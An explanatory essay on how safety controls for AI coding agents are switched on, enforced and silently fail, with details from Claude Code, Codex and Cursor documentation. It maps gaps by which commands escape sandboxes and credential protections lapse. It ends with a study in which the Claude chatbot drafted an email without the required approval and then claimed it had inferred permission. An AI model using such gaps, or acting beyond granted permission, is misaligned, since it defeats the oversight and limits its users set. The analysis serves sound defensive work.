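# Ambient and explicitly invoked safety controls for AI agents, and how each fails

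## Two ways a safety control comes to be switched on

A coding agent is a program in which a language model does software work by running commands on a real machine. Developers use agents to run tests, edit files, install packages and change databases, and one mistaken command can destroy data or send it to the wrong place. Safety controls limit which commands run and what a running command can reach. Some turn on automatically when the environment meets a condition, and others stay off until a person turns them on. This difference affects how often a control is missing when someone needs it and whether anyone finds out in time.

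### From a proposed command to a running process

The model only produces text, so a surrounding program has to carry out its actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program sends the model the user's request, a set of instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to do something, such as list the files in a folder. The program executes the call, appends the output to the conversation and queries the model again. This repeats until the model stops requesting tools, and a single user message can set off hundreds of calls.

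That surrounding program is the harness. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, says the harness's jobs include file access, shell execution, permission checks and the loop itself. Nothing changes on disk until the harness runs the tool, according to a 2026 UT Austin course on coding agents.

Much of what an agent can do comes from one tool, the shell, which takes typed commands and starts other programs. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent can run any command that the user could run from the same terminal. To fix failing tests, for example, the model might propose the command `npm test`. The harness passes it to a shell, which starts a test runner, which may in turn start a database client, a browser and a few helper scripts. Each of these is a child process, a program that another program started and that inherits some of its parent's properties but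 not others. A script may also open a subshell, a second shell with its own copy of the first one's state. The harness handles only the one-line command that the model proposed, but most of the activity happens in the processes that the command starts.

### Ambient and explicitly invoked controls

An ambient control switches on without anyone asking, when something in its surroundings meets its condition. This context signal can be a variable, a folder, the kind of terminal, or a default setting. Automatic headlights work this way, with fading daylight as the signal. Prisma, a toolkit for managing databases, has a similar control for AI agents. According to Prisma's *reset*, the manual page for the command that wipes a database, a forced reset in version 7 stops if the software detects that an AI agent is running it.

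An explicitly invoked control applies only after a person turns it on with a command, flag, setting or mode. A seat belt is an everyday example. Another is Claude Code's sandbox, which uses the operating system to limit which files and network hosts a running command can reach. The sandbox is off by default until someone types `/sandbox` or changes a setting.

The distinction is less sharp than the definitions suggest, because it depends on who turned the control on and when. A developer who enables the sandbox in a personal settings file invokes it once, and it then starts automatically in every project. An administrator can enable it for a whole company, whose developers then work in a sandbox that none of them requested.

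Vendors also move controls from one category to the other. Claude Code sessions used to start in a manual mode, and users who wanted a second model to review the agent's actions had to select that option. With version 2.1.283, Anthropic made the automatic reviewer the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. A control is ambient for a user who did nothing to get it in the current session, even if users previously had to select it.

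"Ambient" has an older and quite different meaning in security writing. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines ambient authority as authority "that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". The paper compares this to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens for anyone who is allowed through. Its real example is Unix file permissions, where a program asks to open a file without presenting a credential, and the request succeeds or fails.

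Writing on agents uses the term in the same sense. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) applies it to credentials and permissions that are automatically available wherever the agent runs, and treats them as a key risk. Ambient authority is therefore power that a program has without requesting it, whereas an ambient control is a limit that applies without anyone having to invoke it. An agent in a developer's terminal typically has the developer's ambient authority from its first command, whether or not any ambient control is active.

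### What enforces a control is a separate question

How a safety control is switched on does not determine how firmly it holds afterwards. A control that switches on automatically can be weak, and so can one that someone switches on deliberately. There are four main ways to enforce a control on a coding agent.

An instruction to the model is the weakest kind of safety control. Claude Code loads a file called CLAUDE.md from the project folder at the start of each session, so any safety rules in it reach the model without the user doing anything. Anthropic warns that the model tries to follow the file but is not guaranteed to comply strictly, and that such instructions are "not a hard enforcement layer". A limit that the user types into the chat, such as "don't push", is also an instruction, and it can be lost when the harness condenses a long conversation. In Claude Code's automatic mode,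 the reviewer also reads typed limits and blocks actions they forbid, but Anthropic notes that this protection disappears too if condensing removes the message. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for a hard guarantee.

Deny rules, approval prompts, which require the user's decision before an action runs, and automatic reviewers are all checks in the harness. They act on a tool call before it runs, and a deny rule does not rely on the model to follow it. Scott Logic, a software consultancy, points out that a check before execution can only block or allow a call, and does not constrain what the program does once it is running. In the testing example, the harness can refuse `npm test`, but it cannot control the helper scripts once it has allowed the command.

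The operating system can enforce limits for as long as a command runs, and Scott Logic notes that a process sandbox also applies to any process the sandboxed one launches. Codex comes with such a sandbox switched on. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that, by default, commands have no network access and can write only within the active workspace. OpenAI treats this boundary as separate from its approval policy, which sets when the agent must stop and ask. UT Austin also teaches the two as independent settings, and Anthropic divides its own product in much the same way.

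Bolin explains that Codex also describes the sandbox in the model's prompt. The same rule therefore exists both as text, which the model may or may not follow, and as a limit that the sandbox enforces either way. Someone who read only the prompt could not tell whether the text or the sandbox was restricting the agent.

The last point at which a rule can be enforced is the protected resource itself. AWS's *Amazon RDS Now Provides Database Deletion Protection* (2018) describes a setting that prevents any user from deleting a hosted Amazon database, whether through the web console, the command line or the programming interface. The setting applies regardless of which process sent the request or how far down the chain that process was. However, it doesn't prevent deletion of the records inside the database, and someone with the right permissions can turn it off in a few clicks.

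Crossing the two questions gives eight combinations, and real products fill all of them.

| What enforces the control | Ambient | Explicitly invoked |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the model | CLAUDE.md, which loads from the project folder | A limit that the user types into the chat |
| Check in the harness | Claude Code's automatic reviewer, now the usual starting mode | Claude Code's plan mode, which in most sessions blocks edits until the user approves a plan |
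| Operating system | Codex's sandbox, on by default | Claude Code's sandbox, off until someone enables it |
| Protected resource | Amazon's deletion protection, on by default when a user creates a database in the console with the "production" option | The same protection, when an owner turns it on for an existing database |

The ambient controls in the left-hand column range from a text file that the model may ignore to a refusal by the database service, so you can't judge how strong a control is just from knowing that it is ambient. The controls in the right-hand column cover the same range of strength.

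The operating-system row is the most instructive. Codex and Claude Code use nearly identical enforcement technology for their sandboxes, built on Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Yet someone who installs both on a supported machine and changes nothing gets a sandbox from Codex but not from Claude Code, and the trigger alone accounts for the difference.

Prisma's agent detection does not fit any of the four rows well. The check sits in the command-line tool, between the harness and the database, and applies only to those who use that tool. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) concedes that no tool can physically stop a process that holds the database's credentials from connecting directly. Prisma 8 addresses part of the problem by having no reset command, which protects everyone who uses the tool, human or agent, and needs no context signal.

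*Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026) finds in its survey of agent frameworks that projects with weak isolation often have weaker checks in front of it as well. Every project that isolated its tools in containers also had a policy engine, a component that tests actions against written rules, compared with 23% of projects without containers. Harnesses that run tools directly in the host process more often relied on user confirmation or on filtering commands. This is a correlation across projects and does not measure accidents.

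### How a control comes to be missing

There are three failures to keep apart, because they call for different remedies.

The control may never have started. An ambient control fails to start when the context signal is absent or the software does not recognise it. Prisma (2025) lists Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Cursor, Aider and Replit among the agents its tool can detect, and a detector of this sort may have no signal to react to when a new agent appears. An explicitly invoked control usually fails to start because nobody turned it on, though it may also be unable to start on a particular machine after someone turns it on.

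In a coverage gap, the control is on and works as designed, but some action or process lies outside it. For example, Codex's sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex itself provides. Bolin states that tools from MCP servers, which are add-on programs that give an agent extra abilities, must enforce their own guardrails. Restarting the sandbox would not close this gap, because the sandbox is not broken.

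The third failure is false belief, in which the user wrongly thinks a control is on. Because it concerns what the user believes, it can occur alongside either of the other two failures. It can also begin partway through a session. For example, a user may type a limit into the chat and keep relying on it after the harness has condensed the conversation and the model no longer receives that sentence.

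Interfaces can encourage the mistake. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) notes that many systems show that an agent is working in a sandbox but do not show the sandbox's health, such as whether any activity has leaked out. The paper proposes displaying that information, but warns that a poor measure of health could mislead users.

A milder case comes from Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a separate program that can put a whole Claude Code session inside a boundary. If the user's default settings file does not exist, the runtime starts anyway under built-in restrictions, and Anthropic cautions users that starting without an error does not prove their settings loaded. The built-in restrictions block network access and most file writes, so a user who wrongly assumes their settings loaded is still protected, though not by the rules they wrote.

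A control fails silently when it is not in force and the user gets no warning of this before harm is done. Engineers also say that a control that cannot work fails open if the pending action goes ahead without it, and fails closed if the harness or the operating system refuses the action.

Controls that fail open often fail silently too, but not always. When a package that Claude Code's sandbox needs is missing, Claude Code fails open by default and runs commands without the sandbox. Anthropic's documentation of May 2026 described a warning at that point, so the failure was not silent if a user was there to read it. A setting makes the program exit instead. OpenAI's automatic reviewer fails closed by default: if the review breaks down or times out, the action does not run. Claude Code likewise denies an action when its server-side reviewer returns no verdict. Developers may find this annoying,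 but they learn that something is wrong because the work stops.

A control can fail open or closed only if something has triggered it. A sandbox that nobody started does neither, because no part of it is running to refuse a command or print a warning. The same is true of an ambient control whose signal never appeared. Unless the interface displays the control's state, as Claude Code's status bar does for permission modes, such a session looks the same as one in which the control is on but has had nothing to block.

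## What security theory predicts about silent failure

A missing control can go unnoticed for the same reason as a flaw in access control. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder explained that normal use rarely involves trying unwanted routes to a file, so people don't notice that those routes exist. The paper presents eight design principles as warnings, not absolute rules. Several of them, along with later work on authority and human error, bear on whether a control should start automatically or wait for someone to start it.

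### Which way a mistake falls

The principle of fail-safe defaults is to deny access unless a listed condition permits it, rather than allow access unless a listed condition forbids it. Saltzer and Schroeder prefer this approach because it makes a designer's mistakes easier to notice. If the designer leaves out a permission, the system refuses a legitimate request and the user soon finds out, whereas leaving out a prohibition allows access that should have been refused, which "may go unnoticed in normal use".

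By this test, Prisma's agent detection and Claude Code's optional sandbox have the same weakness, although one is ambient and the other is explicitly invoked. Each starts from full access and restricts it only once something triggers it. Codex's default sandbox starts from restricted access, so a developer whose settings are too tight finds out when a command fails. The principle therefore supports an ambient control only if it restricts by default and relaxes only when given a reason.

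A small bug illustrates the difference. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) presents ScopeGate, a program that checks an agent's tool calls against rules written by a human operator. An early version let a payment through when its amount was "not a number", a special value that computers use for undefined results. Checking whether this value exceeds a ceiling always returns false, so a rule that refuses payments above the ceiling never blocks it. The corrected version allows a payment only if the amount is a finite number between zero and the ceiling.

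Complete mediation, another of the 1975 principles, requires a check on every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. It also requires a foolproof way to identify who is making each request, and scepticism about any design that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check. Agent detectors meet these requirements poorly, because an environment variable is weak evidence of who is making a request, and a program that reads it only at start-up may rely on an outdated value. A flag typed at the start of a session is also a remembered decision. The principle therefore favours enforcement at a point that every request must pass, such as the operating system or the database, over either trigger.

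Mellafe Zuvic audited the public code of three toolkits for building agents, which were LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three limit which tools an agent has, but by default none checks the values in each call against a policy and refuses calls that fail. An agent that is allowed to change a payout account can therefore change it to any well-formed account number. In a test with a simulated merchant, LangChain's default code switched the payout account to an attacker's, while ScopeGate refused the identical call. The test used a fixed bad request, so it doesn't measure how often a model would make one. Developers can add an approval step themselves, which makes the missing check an explicitly invoked control, and the agent still works if they leave it out.

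Psychological acceptability is the principle that most clearly favours ambient controls. Saltzer and Schroeder want interfaces easy enough that users apply protection "routinely and automatically", and an ambient control requires no action. However, they also want the mechanism to match the user's own idea of what needs protecting. A control that depends on a variable the user has never heard of is a poor match, because the user can't predict when it will be on. Typing `/sandbox` takes effort, but a user who types it knows that there is a sandbox.

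### Authority that nobody selected

A program can pass every access check and still do damage if it uses a legitimate permission for the wrong purpose. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) gives the standard example, a lightly altered account of events at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Engineers there gave a compiler permission to write to files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. The billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write to that file, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

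The compiler was a deputy, a program acting for someone else. It held power from two sources, its own permission and the user's, and had no way to indicate which one it meant to use for a given file. Hardy stresses that the code was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong when engineers gave the compiler its own permission. An obvious patch was to make the compiler check for the directory's name, but that name hadn't existed when the programmers wrote the code. Lists of known agents go out of date in the same way. Patching rule by rule also made the system harder to understand. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

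*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the problem for language-model agents. Let R be the set of permitted pairs of an actor and a resource. The agent is a confused deputy when it accesses a resource for a user and

(user, resource) ∉ R, but (agent, resource) ∈ R.

For example, an employee without access to the personnel database might ask a company assistant to show everyone's salaries. If the assistant has access and answers, the employee has used the assistant's authority to read the data.

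This definition does not fit most coding agents, because they usually have the same access as the developer, but Hardy's broader point about purpose still applies. Suppose a developer asks an agent to reset a test database, and the password for the production database is available in the same terminal. The developer is allowed to use both passwords, so a permission check would not stop the agent from using the wrong one.

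Miller and colleagues trace such confusion to ambient authority, because a program that can't identify which authority it is using can't tie each authority to a purpose. Like Hardy, they propose using capabilities, which are references to resources that also carry permission to use them. The compiler would hold one capability for its own records and receive another from the user for debugging output. Miller and colleagues caution that separate capabilities don't help if a program tries all of them on every resource. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capability systems and ordinary access control are fundamentally different.

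The case for explicit selection applies to powers. For limits, the same reasoning favours ambient controls, even though they take effect without anyone choosing them, as ambient authority does. The difference is in what happens when someone forgets. A program that must select an authority and fails to do so can't act, and someone notices, but if a person must select a limit and forgets, the agent runs without it.

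Yee (2002) argues in *User Interaction Design for Secure Systems* that people should be able to see what authority they have given to programs and take it back. Ambient authority makes both difficult because the user never made a separate grant to review or cancel. Applied to safeguards, the visibility requirement favours whichever control displays its current state. Without that display, a user who typed a command an hour ago knows that the control started but not whether it is still running.

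Miller and colleagues describe a way to make access revocable. A resource's owner gives a program access to a go-between that forwards requests to the resource, and can later stop the forwarding. This cuts off the program and any other program it shared that access with. A developer could give an agent a connection through a go-between instead of the database password. Closing the connection would then cut off the agent and any helper scripts that depended on it.

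### Being wrong about the mode

Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, examined roughly 1,000 slips, or unintended actions. One type is the mode error, in which a person does something that would be right if the system were in a different state. The name comes from text editors with one mode for entering text and another for giving commands. In one experimental editor, a user who tried to insert the word "edit" while the program was in command mode destroyed the whole manuscript, and then the means of undoing the damage. The user typed the intended word correctly but was wrong about which mode the editor was in.

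A developer makes the same kind of error by leaving an agent unattended while wrongly believing that its sandbox is on. The theory favours controls that are always on, because users cannot mistake one state for another when there is only one. If a control can be on or off, an explicitly invoked one has an advantage, since the user took the action that changed its state. An ambient control may change state without the user intending it, for instance when a developer opens a familiar project in a different terminal. Researchers have since studied mode errors experimentally in text editors and aircraft cockpits.

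The advantage of explicit invocation depends on the person remembering to do it. Norman gives the example of driving to a fish shop by almost the same route as the way home. A driver who is thinking of something else misses the one turn that differs and arrives home without fish. A developer can easily forget a sandbox command in the same way if only certain projects need it. Sometimes a person thinks of an action, doesn't perform it, and later remembers having done it. One of Norman's examples is a computer user who thought of typing the character that deletes a line but never pressed the key.

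Norman's analysis suggests that someone who forgets a flag may not soon realise it, because omissions are harder to detect than wrong actions. To catch a slip, a person needs to notice a difference between what they intended and what happened, and someone who has forgotten both the step and the intention has almost no difference to notice.

Better feedback can help with either kind of control. A follow-up paper from 1983, *Design rules based on analyses of human error*, drew design advice from the study of slips. According to the summary in O'Reilly's *Well-known User-Interface Design Rules*, it recommends better feedback about the system's state for mode errors and reminders for forgotten intentions. Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, applies the point about feedback to industrial automation and blames accidents on inadequate feedback, not on automation itself. If that is right,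 whether people notice a missing control depends less on how the control starts than on what the screen shows when it hasn't started.

### A calculation with invented numbers

The principles pull in different directions, and a calculation helps to show what the choice turns on. All the numbers here are invented. A company runs 1,000 agent sessions with an ambient control and 1,000 with an explicitly invoked one. The ambient control's context signal is missing in 2% of sessions, and someone notices in time in 5% of those cases. Developers forget the flag for the other control in 30% of sessions, and notice in time in 60% of those. The number of silent failures is

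sessions × share with the control missing × (1 − share noticed).

| | Ambient control | Explicitly invoked control |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Control missing | 20 | 300 |
| Noticed in time | 1 | 180 |
| Silent failures | 19 | 120 |
| Silent share of failures | 95% | 40% |

On these numbers, the ambient control is much safer than the explicit one, although a larger share of its failures is silent. Nearly every one of its failures would come as a surprise, so a team that judged it only by its failures would underrate it. For the explicit control to do equally well, developers would have to forget the flag in fewer than 5% of sessions. If Norman's point about omissions holds strongly, and developers notice a forgotten flag only 5% of the time, the explicit control's silent failures rise from 120 to 285. A silent failure leads to an accident only if the agent also attempts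 something that the control would have stopped.

If the company updates its machine image, the template for setting up developers' computers, and the new version lacks the context signal, the ambient control is missing in all 1,000 sessions. If 5% of these failures are noticed, as before, the other 950 are silent, almost eight times as many as with the forgotten flag.

This can happen because every session depends on the same signal, so the failures are correlated. Forgotten flags are mostly independent, since one developer's lapse doesn't make a colleague forget. If each session independently has a 12% chance of a silent failure, 1,000 sessions will almost always produce between 90 and 150 failures. Flags can still fail together, for example if everyone starts the agent from a shared script and someone deletes the flag from it. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least common mechanism,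 which applies to both the shared signal and the shared script, designers should minimise the machinery that all users depend on, partly because a mistake in it can harm everyone.

An average can hide this risk. A 2% rate of missing signals might mean 20 scattered failures in every 1,000 sessions, or it might mean that one batch of 1,000 in every fifty has no protection and the other forty-nine have no failures. The average is the same, but only the second pattern exposes the whole company at once.

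On the other hand, only one person needs to find a shared fault. If the sessions run one after another and each has an independent 5% chance of revealing the fault, the first discovery comes after 19 silent failures on average. The company could then repair the image and avoid most of the 950. This requires that the developer who finds the fault reports it, and that the chances are independent. If no screen displays the control's state, everyone may miss the fault for the same reason.

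All of this depends on how often a control is missing and how often someone notices, and neither theory nor Norman's collection gives those rates. The collection contains only slips that the person or an observer recorded soon afterwards, so it leaves out those nobody noticed, and it doesn't count the occasions when people did everything right. To measure the rates, someone would need to check independently whether the control was on in each session, including those where nothing went wrong.

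## Product documentation: what agent sandboxes cover and what happens when they cannot start

A vendor's manual can't provide those rates, but it can specify what a sandbox covers, who may loosen it and what the program does when the sandbox fails to start. Those details determine whether anyone gets a chance to notice a failure.

### Where three agents start from

Codex turns its sandbox on by default, while Claude Code leaves its sandbox off. Under OpenAI's `on-request` policy, Codex asks before going outside the sandbox. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, relies on approval prompts. According to Cursor's *LLM Safety and Controls*, the agent asks before running any terminal command, and an approved command has the same access as the user's account. Users who want isolation have to set it up separately, for example with a virtual machine.

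| | Sandbox on by default? | How it comes on | If it cannot start | Who can loosen it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (October–November 2026) | No | `/sandbox`, a settings file or company policy | Commands run without it, unless `failIfUnavailable` is on | The user, and for some limits the settings file in a repository; company policy narrows both |
| Codex (May–June 2026) | Yes | Automatically | Unclear | The user, up to full access, unless company rules restrict the choice |
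| Cursor (May 2026) | No, approval prompts instead | The user sets up a virtual machine or restricts file permissions | Depends on what the user set up | The user can switch to automatic approval; enterprise teams can set the policy |

The unclear entry for Codex matters more than it would for Claude Code, because people who did not have to turn a sandbox on have little reason to check that it started.

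Removing all of Codex's limits requires both the unrestricted sandbox mode and a policy of never asking for approval, a combination OpenAI calls full access. Until April 2026, full access was the only alternative to frequent prompts. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) presents OpenAI's automatic reviewer as a third option. The sandbox stays on, and a separate agent decides on requests to cross its boundary.

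Products vary more than these three suggest. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven harnesses. They range from Mini-SWE-Agent, a research agent of roughly 100 lines whose only safety controls are limits on cost and number of steps, to Codex, which has written rules, a model that reviews approvals, and an operating-system sandbox for three platforms.

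### Turning on Claude Code's sandbox

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced Claude Code's sandbox. A year later, the sandbox ran on macOS, Linux and WSL2 (a Linux environment inside Windows), but not on native Windows, where Anthropic says Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed.

Typing `/sandbox` opens a panel where the user picks a mode. Claude Code saves the choice in the current project's local settings, so it applies only to that project. A developer who turns the sandbox on in one repository and then opens another has no sandbox there, which can easily lead to the mode error that Norman described. Setting `sandbox.enabled` in the personal settings file avoids this by covering every project.

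Inside the sandbox, a command can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folder the user has added. By default, it can read almost the whole computer, including files that hold passwords and keys. It can reach the network only through a proxy, a program that checks each hostname against an initially empty list. In manual mode, the user decides about each new host, while in auto mode the agent names the hosts a command needs and the automatic reviewer considers them together with the command.

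The sandbox also blocks writes to files inside the project folder that Claude Code loads its configuration and code from. A command that could edit these files could grant itself permissions for later.

Before version 2.1.324, turning on Claude Code's sandbox also meant that, by default, it stopped asking for approval of most commands that ran inside the sandbox. According to Anthropic's settings reference, newer versions follow the user's ordinary approval rules and permission mode unless the user also turns on automatic approval. The same sandbox setting can therefore produce different numbers of approval prompts depending on the installed version.

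### When it cannot start

The sandbox needs nothing extra on macOS, but on Linux and WSL2 it needs the packages bubblewrap, to isolate files, and socat, to relay network traffic. If either package is missing or the platform is unsupported, the agent runs without the sandbox by default.

It is unclear whether Claude Code still warns the user, and therefore whether the control also fails silently. The May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Sandboxing* mentioned the warning, but the October version and the late-November settings reference mention only the fallback. Anthropic rewrote much of the page between May and October, so the warning may well still exist.

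If a required package is missing, the `/sandbox` panel shows only a list of dependencies, which helps only users who already suspect a problem and open the panel.

When the sandbox fails open, the other checks remain. Automatic approval applies only to commands that run inside the sandbox, so a command that runs outside it should still face whatever permission rules and reviewer the session has. The session is then about as well protected as one in which nobody turned the sandbox on, but the user thinks the sandbox is running and so may give the agent more freedom.

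The `failIfUnavailable` setting makes Claude Code exit if the sandbox is unavailable at startup. If the startup check succeeds but the sandbox then fails to initialise, the session stays open and Claude Code refuses each command that it should have sandboxed. Anthropic notes that a session in a cloud environment it hosts can start despite this setting, with a warning, and doesn't enforce the user's own file and network rules for the sandbox.

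The sandbox may not work even with the packages installed. On Ubuntu 24.04 and later, the default security policy stops bubblewrap from creating the isolation it needs, and an administrator has to add an exception. In a container without special privileges, bubblewrap can't set up part of its file system, and sandboxed commands fail with an error. This way of failing is better for the user because a broken command is hard to miss. A setting gets the commands working again, but Anthropic says it considerably weakens security and recommends it only where the container already provides the necessary isolation.

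### Retrying a blocked command outside

A working sandbox sometimes blocks legitimate work, so Claude Code lets the model retry a failed command outside the sandbox, with the user's full access. In an interactive terminal session, the permission mode determines who approves the retry.

| Permission mode | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Auto, the built-in starting mode | A second model, which evaluates the command |
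| Manual, or automatic acceptance of edits | The user, through a prompt that labels the command as unsandboxed |
| "Don't ask" | Nobody; Claude Code refuses the retry |
| Bypass permissions | Nobody; the command runs |

Plan mode has its own rules. In May 2026, Anthropic described every retry as needing the user's permission. Auto mode is now Anthropic's default, so a model usually decides whether a command may leave the sandbox. The sandbox technology hasn't changed, but someone who learned how it worked in the spring would now be wrong about who makes that decision.

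A developer who gets tired of approving a harmless command can write an allow rule that approves it every time. Anthropic explains that the same rule also approves a retry of that command outside the sandbox, with no prompt, which the developer probably didn't intend. A separate rule can force a prompt on every such retry, and it takes precedence over the allow rule.

Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false turns retries off. Before version 2.1.285, a settings file in a repository could turn them back on for a developer who had disabled them in personal settings, and the developer would have had to read the repository's configuration to find out. Since that version, the developer's stricter value takes precedence.

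### What never enters the sandbox

The sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start. Claude Code's built-in tools for reading files, editing them and fetching web pages follow permission rules instead. Local MCP servers run with the user's full access, and so do command hooks, which are commands the user has set the harness to run at particular moments, such as after each edit. Commands that the user types directly into a session also usually run outside the sandbox.

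Blocking a file in the sandbox settings stops shell commands from reading it, but the agent's file-reading tool can still read it. A permission rule that denies reading the file covers both routes, because Claude Code applies the rule to the file tool and also adds it to the sandbox's list, Anthropic explains. This difference could easily mislead a careful user, since the sandbox rule sounds like the stronger of the two.

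Because of these gaps, Anthropic considers the built-in sandbox not enough on its own for fully unattended runs. It recommends running the whole Claude Code process inside a container, a virtual machine or the separate sandbox runtime, so that file tools, hooks and MCP servers are isolated too.

Some programs, including Docker, don't work in the sandbox. Users can list these programs under `excludedCommands`, and they then run outside the sandbox with full access. The matching is conservative, so a line that chains several commands runs outside the sandbox only if every command is on the list, and a script that calls Docker internally does not count as a Docker command. Anthropic still describes exclusion as "a convenience, not a security boundary".

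According to Anthropic, most database drivers ignore the proxy, so they can't connect from inside the sandbox even to a host that the user has allowed. Anthropic suggests excluding the command that needs the connection from the sandbox and adding a rule that asks the user before each run. A developer whose agent works on a remote database must therefore give up the sandbox for the commands that can destroy records. The remaining protection is the approval prompt, the limits on the database account and any safeguard in the database service.

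### Two credential settings that fail in opposite directions

Since sandboxed commands can read most files, Claude Code offers settings to protect credentials. These settings have no built-in list of credentials, so they protect only the files and variables that someone has named. The simplest option, `deny`, makes a credential unavailable inside the sandbox. With `mask`, a program can still use the credential but receives only a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real value when a request goes out to an approved host.

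To make the swap, the proxy has to decrypt the program's outgoing web traffic, which requires another setting. If a developer turns on masking but forgets that setting, the program still sees only the placeholder, so the secret stays hidden. The server receives the placeholder unchanged and rejects the login, so the developer quickly finds out that something is wrong.

Suppose the developer masks part of a file on Linux, using a search pattern that matches the secret so that the program can still read the rest. If the pattern finds nothing, Claude Code by default skips the entry, and sandboxed commands can read the real file. An update that renames the field holding the token would be enough to cause this. The login keeps working because the program has the real token, so the developer has no failed command to investigate. There may be a message, since the default value is called `warn`.

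Anthropic chose the default because some credentials are legitimately absent. It recommends refusing access instead if the secret might be present and the pattern might miss it. Claude Code already blocks access if the entry names a whole directory, a file larger than 8 MiB or a file that is not ordinary text. On macOS, it blocks masked files outright when file isolation is on.

A person explicitly turns on both of these settings, which belong to the same feature, but they fail differently under Saltzer and Schroeder's test. A forgotten decryption setting denies the program access it should have, and a pattern that misses gives it access it shouldn't have. How a control is started therefore doesn't determine how it fails. Anthropic also suggests checking directly by having the agent print the file in a sandboxed command and seeing whether a placeholder appears.

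### Making the sandbox ambient for a whole company

An organisation can use managed settings to turn on the sandbox for its developers, so they don't have to remember `/sandbox`. An administrator sends these settings to every machine as a file, through device-management software or from Anthropic's servers. They override anything a developer sets, with very few exceptions, all of which make a limit stricter. Anthropic's recommended configuration turns the sandbox on, makes Claude Code exit if the sandbox is unavailable and disables retries outside it. OpenAI has equivalent settings for Codex, and its rules for its own use allow only the read-only and workspace-writing sandbox modes.

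For the developer, the sandbox is now ambient, and the context signal is the presence of the policy on the machine. That signal can go missing like any other. Anthropic's guide for administrators is unusually detailed about what happens in each case:

- If the policy file is absent, Claude Code runs without it.
- If the file exists but isn't valid JSON, the format that Claude Code expects, Claude Code refuses to start.
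- If the operating system denies access to the file and no other policy applies, every session starts without the policy. Two diagnostic commands record the failure, but an interactive session gives no other sign that Anthropic describes.

The last case could arise from an excess of caution, when an administrator protects the file so tightly that developers' accounts can't read it.

Conflicts between policies can also disable the sandbox requirement, and they are harder to notice. If several sources supply settings to one machine, Claude Code by default uses only the highest-ranked source for most settings and ignores the others without a warning. Suppose a security team requires the sandbox through a file on each laptop, and another team later publishes an unrelated rule from Anthropic's online console. The console outranks the file, so the sandbox requirement can lapse on every laptop that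 receives the new rule. As in the machine-image example, the machines share the same fault, so running `/status` in one session would expose it, because recent versions list the sources they skipped. An administrator can also set Claude Code to combine the sources.

Claude Code handles invalid values differently depending on the setting. It treats an unreadable value for enabling the sandbox as on, and an unreadable value for allowing retries outside the sandbox as a refusal. However, it ignores an unreadable value for `failIfUnavailable`, so that one typo can't stop work across the company. That choice is defensible, but the same typo can remove the setting's guarantee on the machines where the sandbox doesn't start. Interactive sessions list invalid entries at startup. Before version 2.1.283, one bad value could make Claude Code discard nearly the whole sandbox policy.

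Even when the policy is in force, developers can loosen the rules somewhat by adding programs to the list of excluded commands in their personal settings. The company has no way to lock that list. Anyone with administrator rights on the laptop can also edit the policy itself. The policy applies only to Claude Code, so it doesn't cover developers who switch to another agent. If the company requires the sandbox on native Windows, Claude Code won't start, so administrators have to move those developers to WSL2 or a container, or exempt them.

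All this is still a large improvement over a command that each developer must remember. One person makes the decision once, and a missing package stops the program instead of removing the limit.

### Checking that commands really run inside

The `/status` command shows which policy Claude Code has selected, but not whether the operating system is enforcing it. Anthropic provides a short test of enforcement, in which the user asks the agent to run a few commands that should have known results in a working sandbox. One tries to create a file in the user's home directory, where sandboxed commands normally can't write. If the file appears and the user hasn't made the home directory writable, something is wrong.

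The agent has to run the test commands, because anything the user types directly usually runs outside the sandbox and would make it look broken. If a command fails and the agent asks to retry it outside the sandbox, the user has to decline. Anthropic gives both instructions, but the second only works if the user is asked. In auto mode, a second model decides whether to allow the retry, and it might approve because creating an empty file seems harmless. The file would then appear even though the sandbox had blocked the first attempt, so it makes sense to run the test in manual mode or with retries disabled.

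The test is valuable because it doesn't depend on any display being accurate. It would catch a missing package, a skipped policy or a setting saved in the wrong project, since all three have the same visible result. But someone has to invoke it explicitly, and it covers only the session in which they run it.

### When a product departs from its own labels

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026 to see how users set permissions and whether the products followed them. The agents were the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork (Anthropic's agent for general desktop work), ChatGPT's chat mode, ChatGPT's agent mode and Codex. The researchers gave each agent access to a test email account or a folder where the product allowed it, assigned it small tasks under each available setting, and then tried to withdraw the access.

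The clearest mismatch was in the Claude chatbot. Its settings for a connected tool were "Always allow", "Blocked" and "Needs approval". With "Needs approval" selected, the chatbot created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log marked the request as requiring no approval. The researchers reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. When they asked the chatbot why, it said it had inferred permission from their request. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of what happened inside the product, but the missing approval prompt and the log entry are separate evidence of the mismatch.

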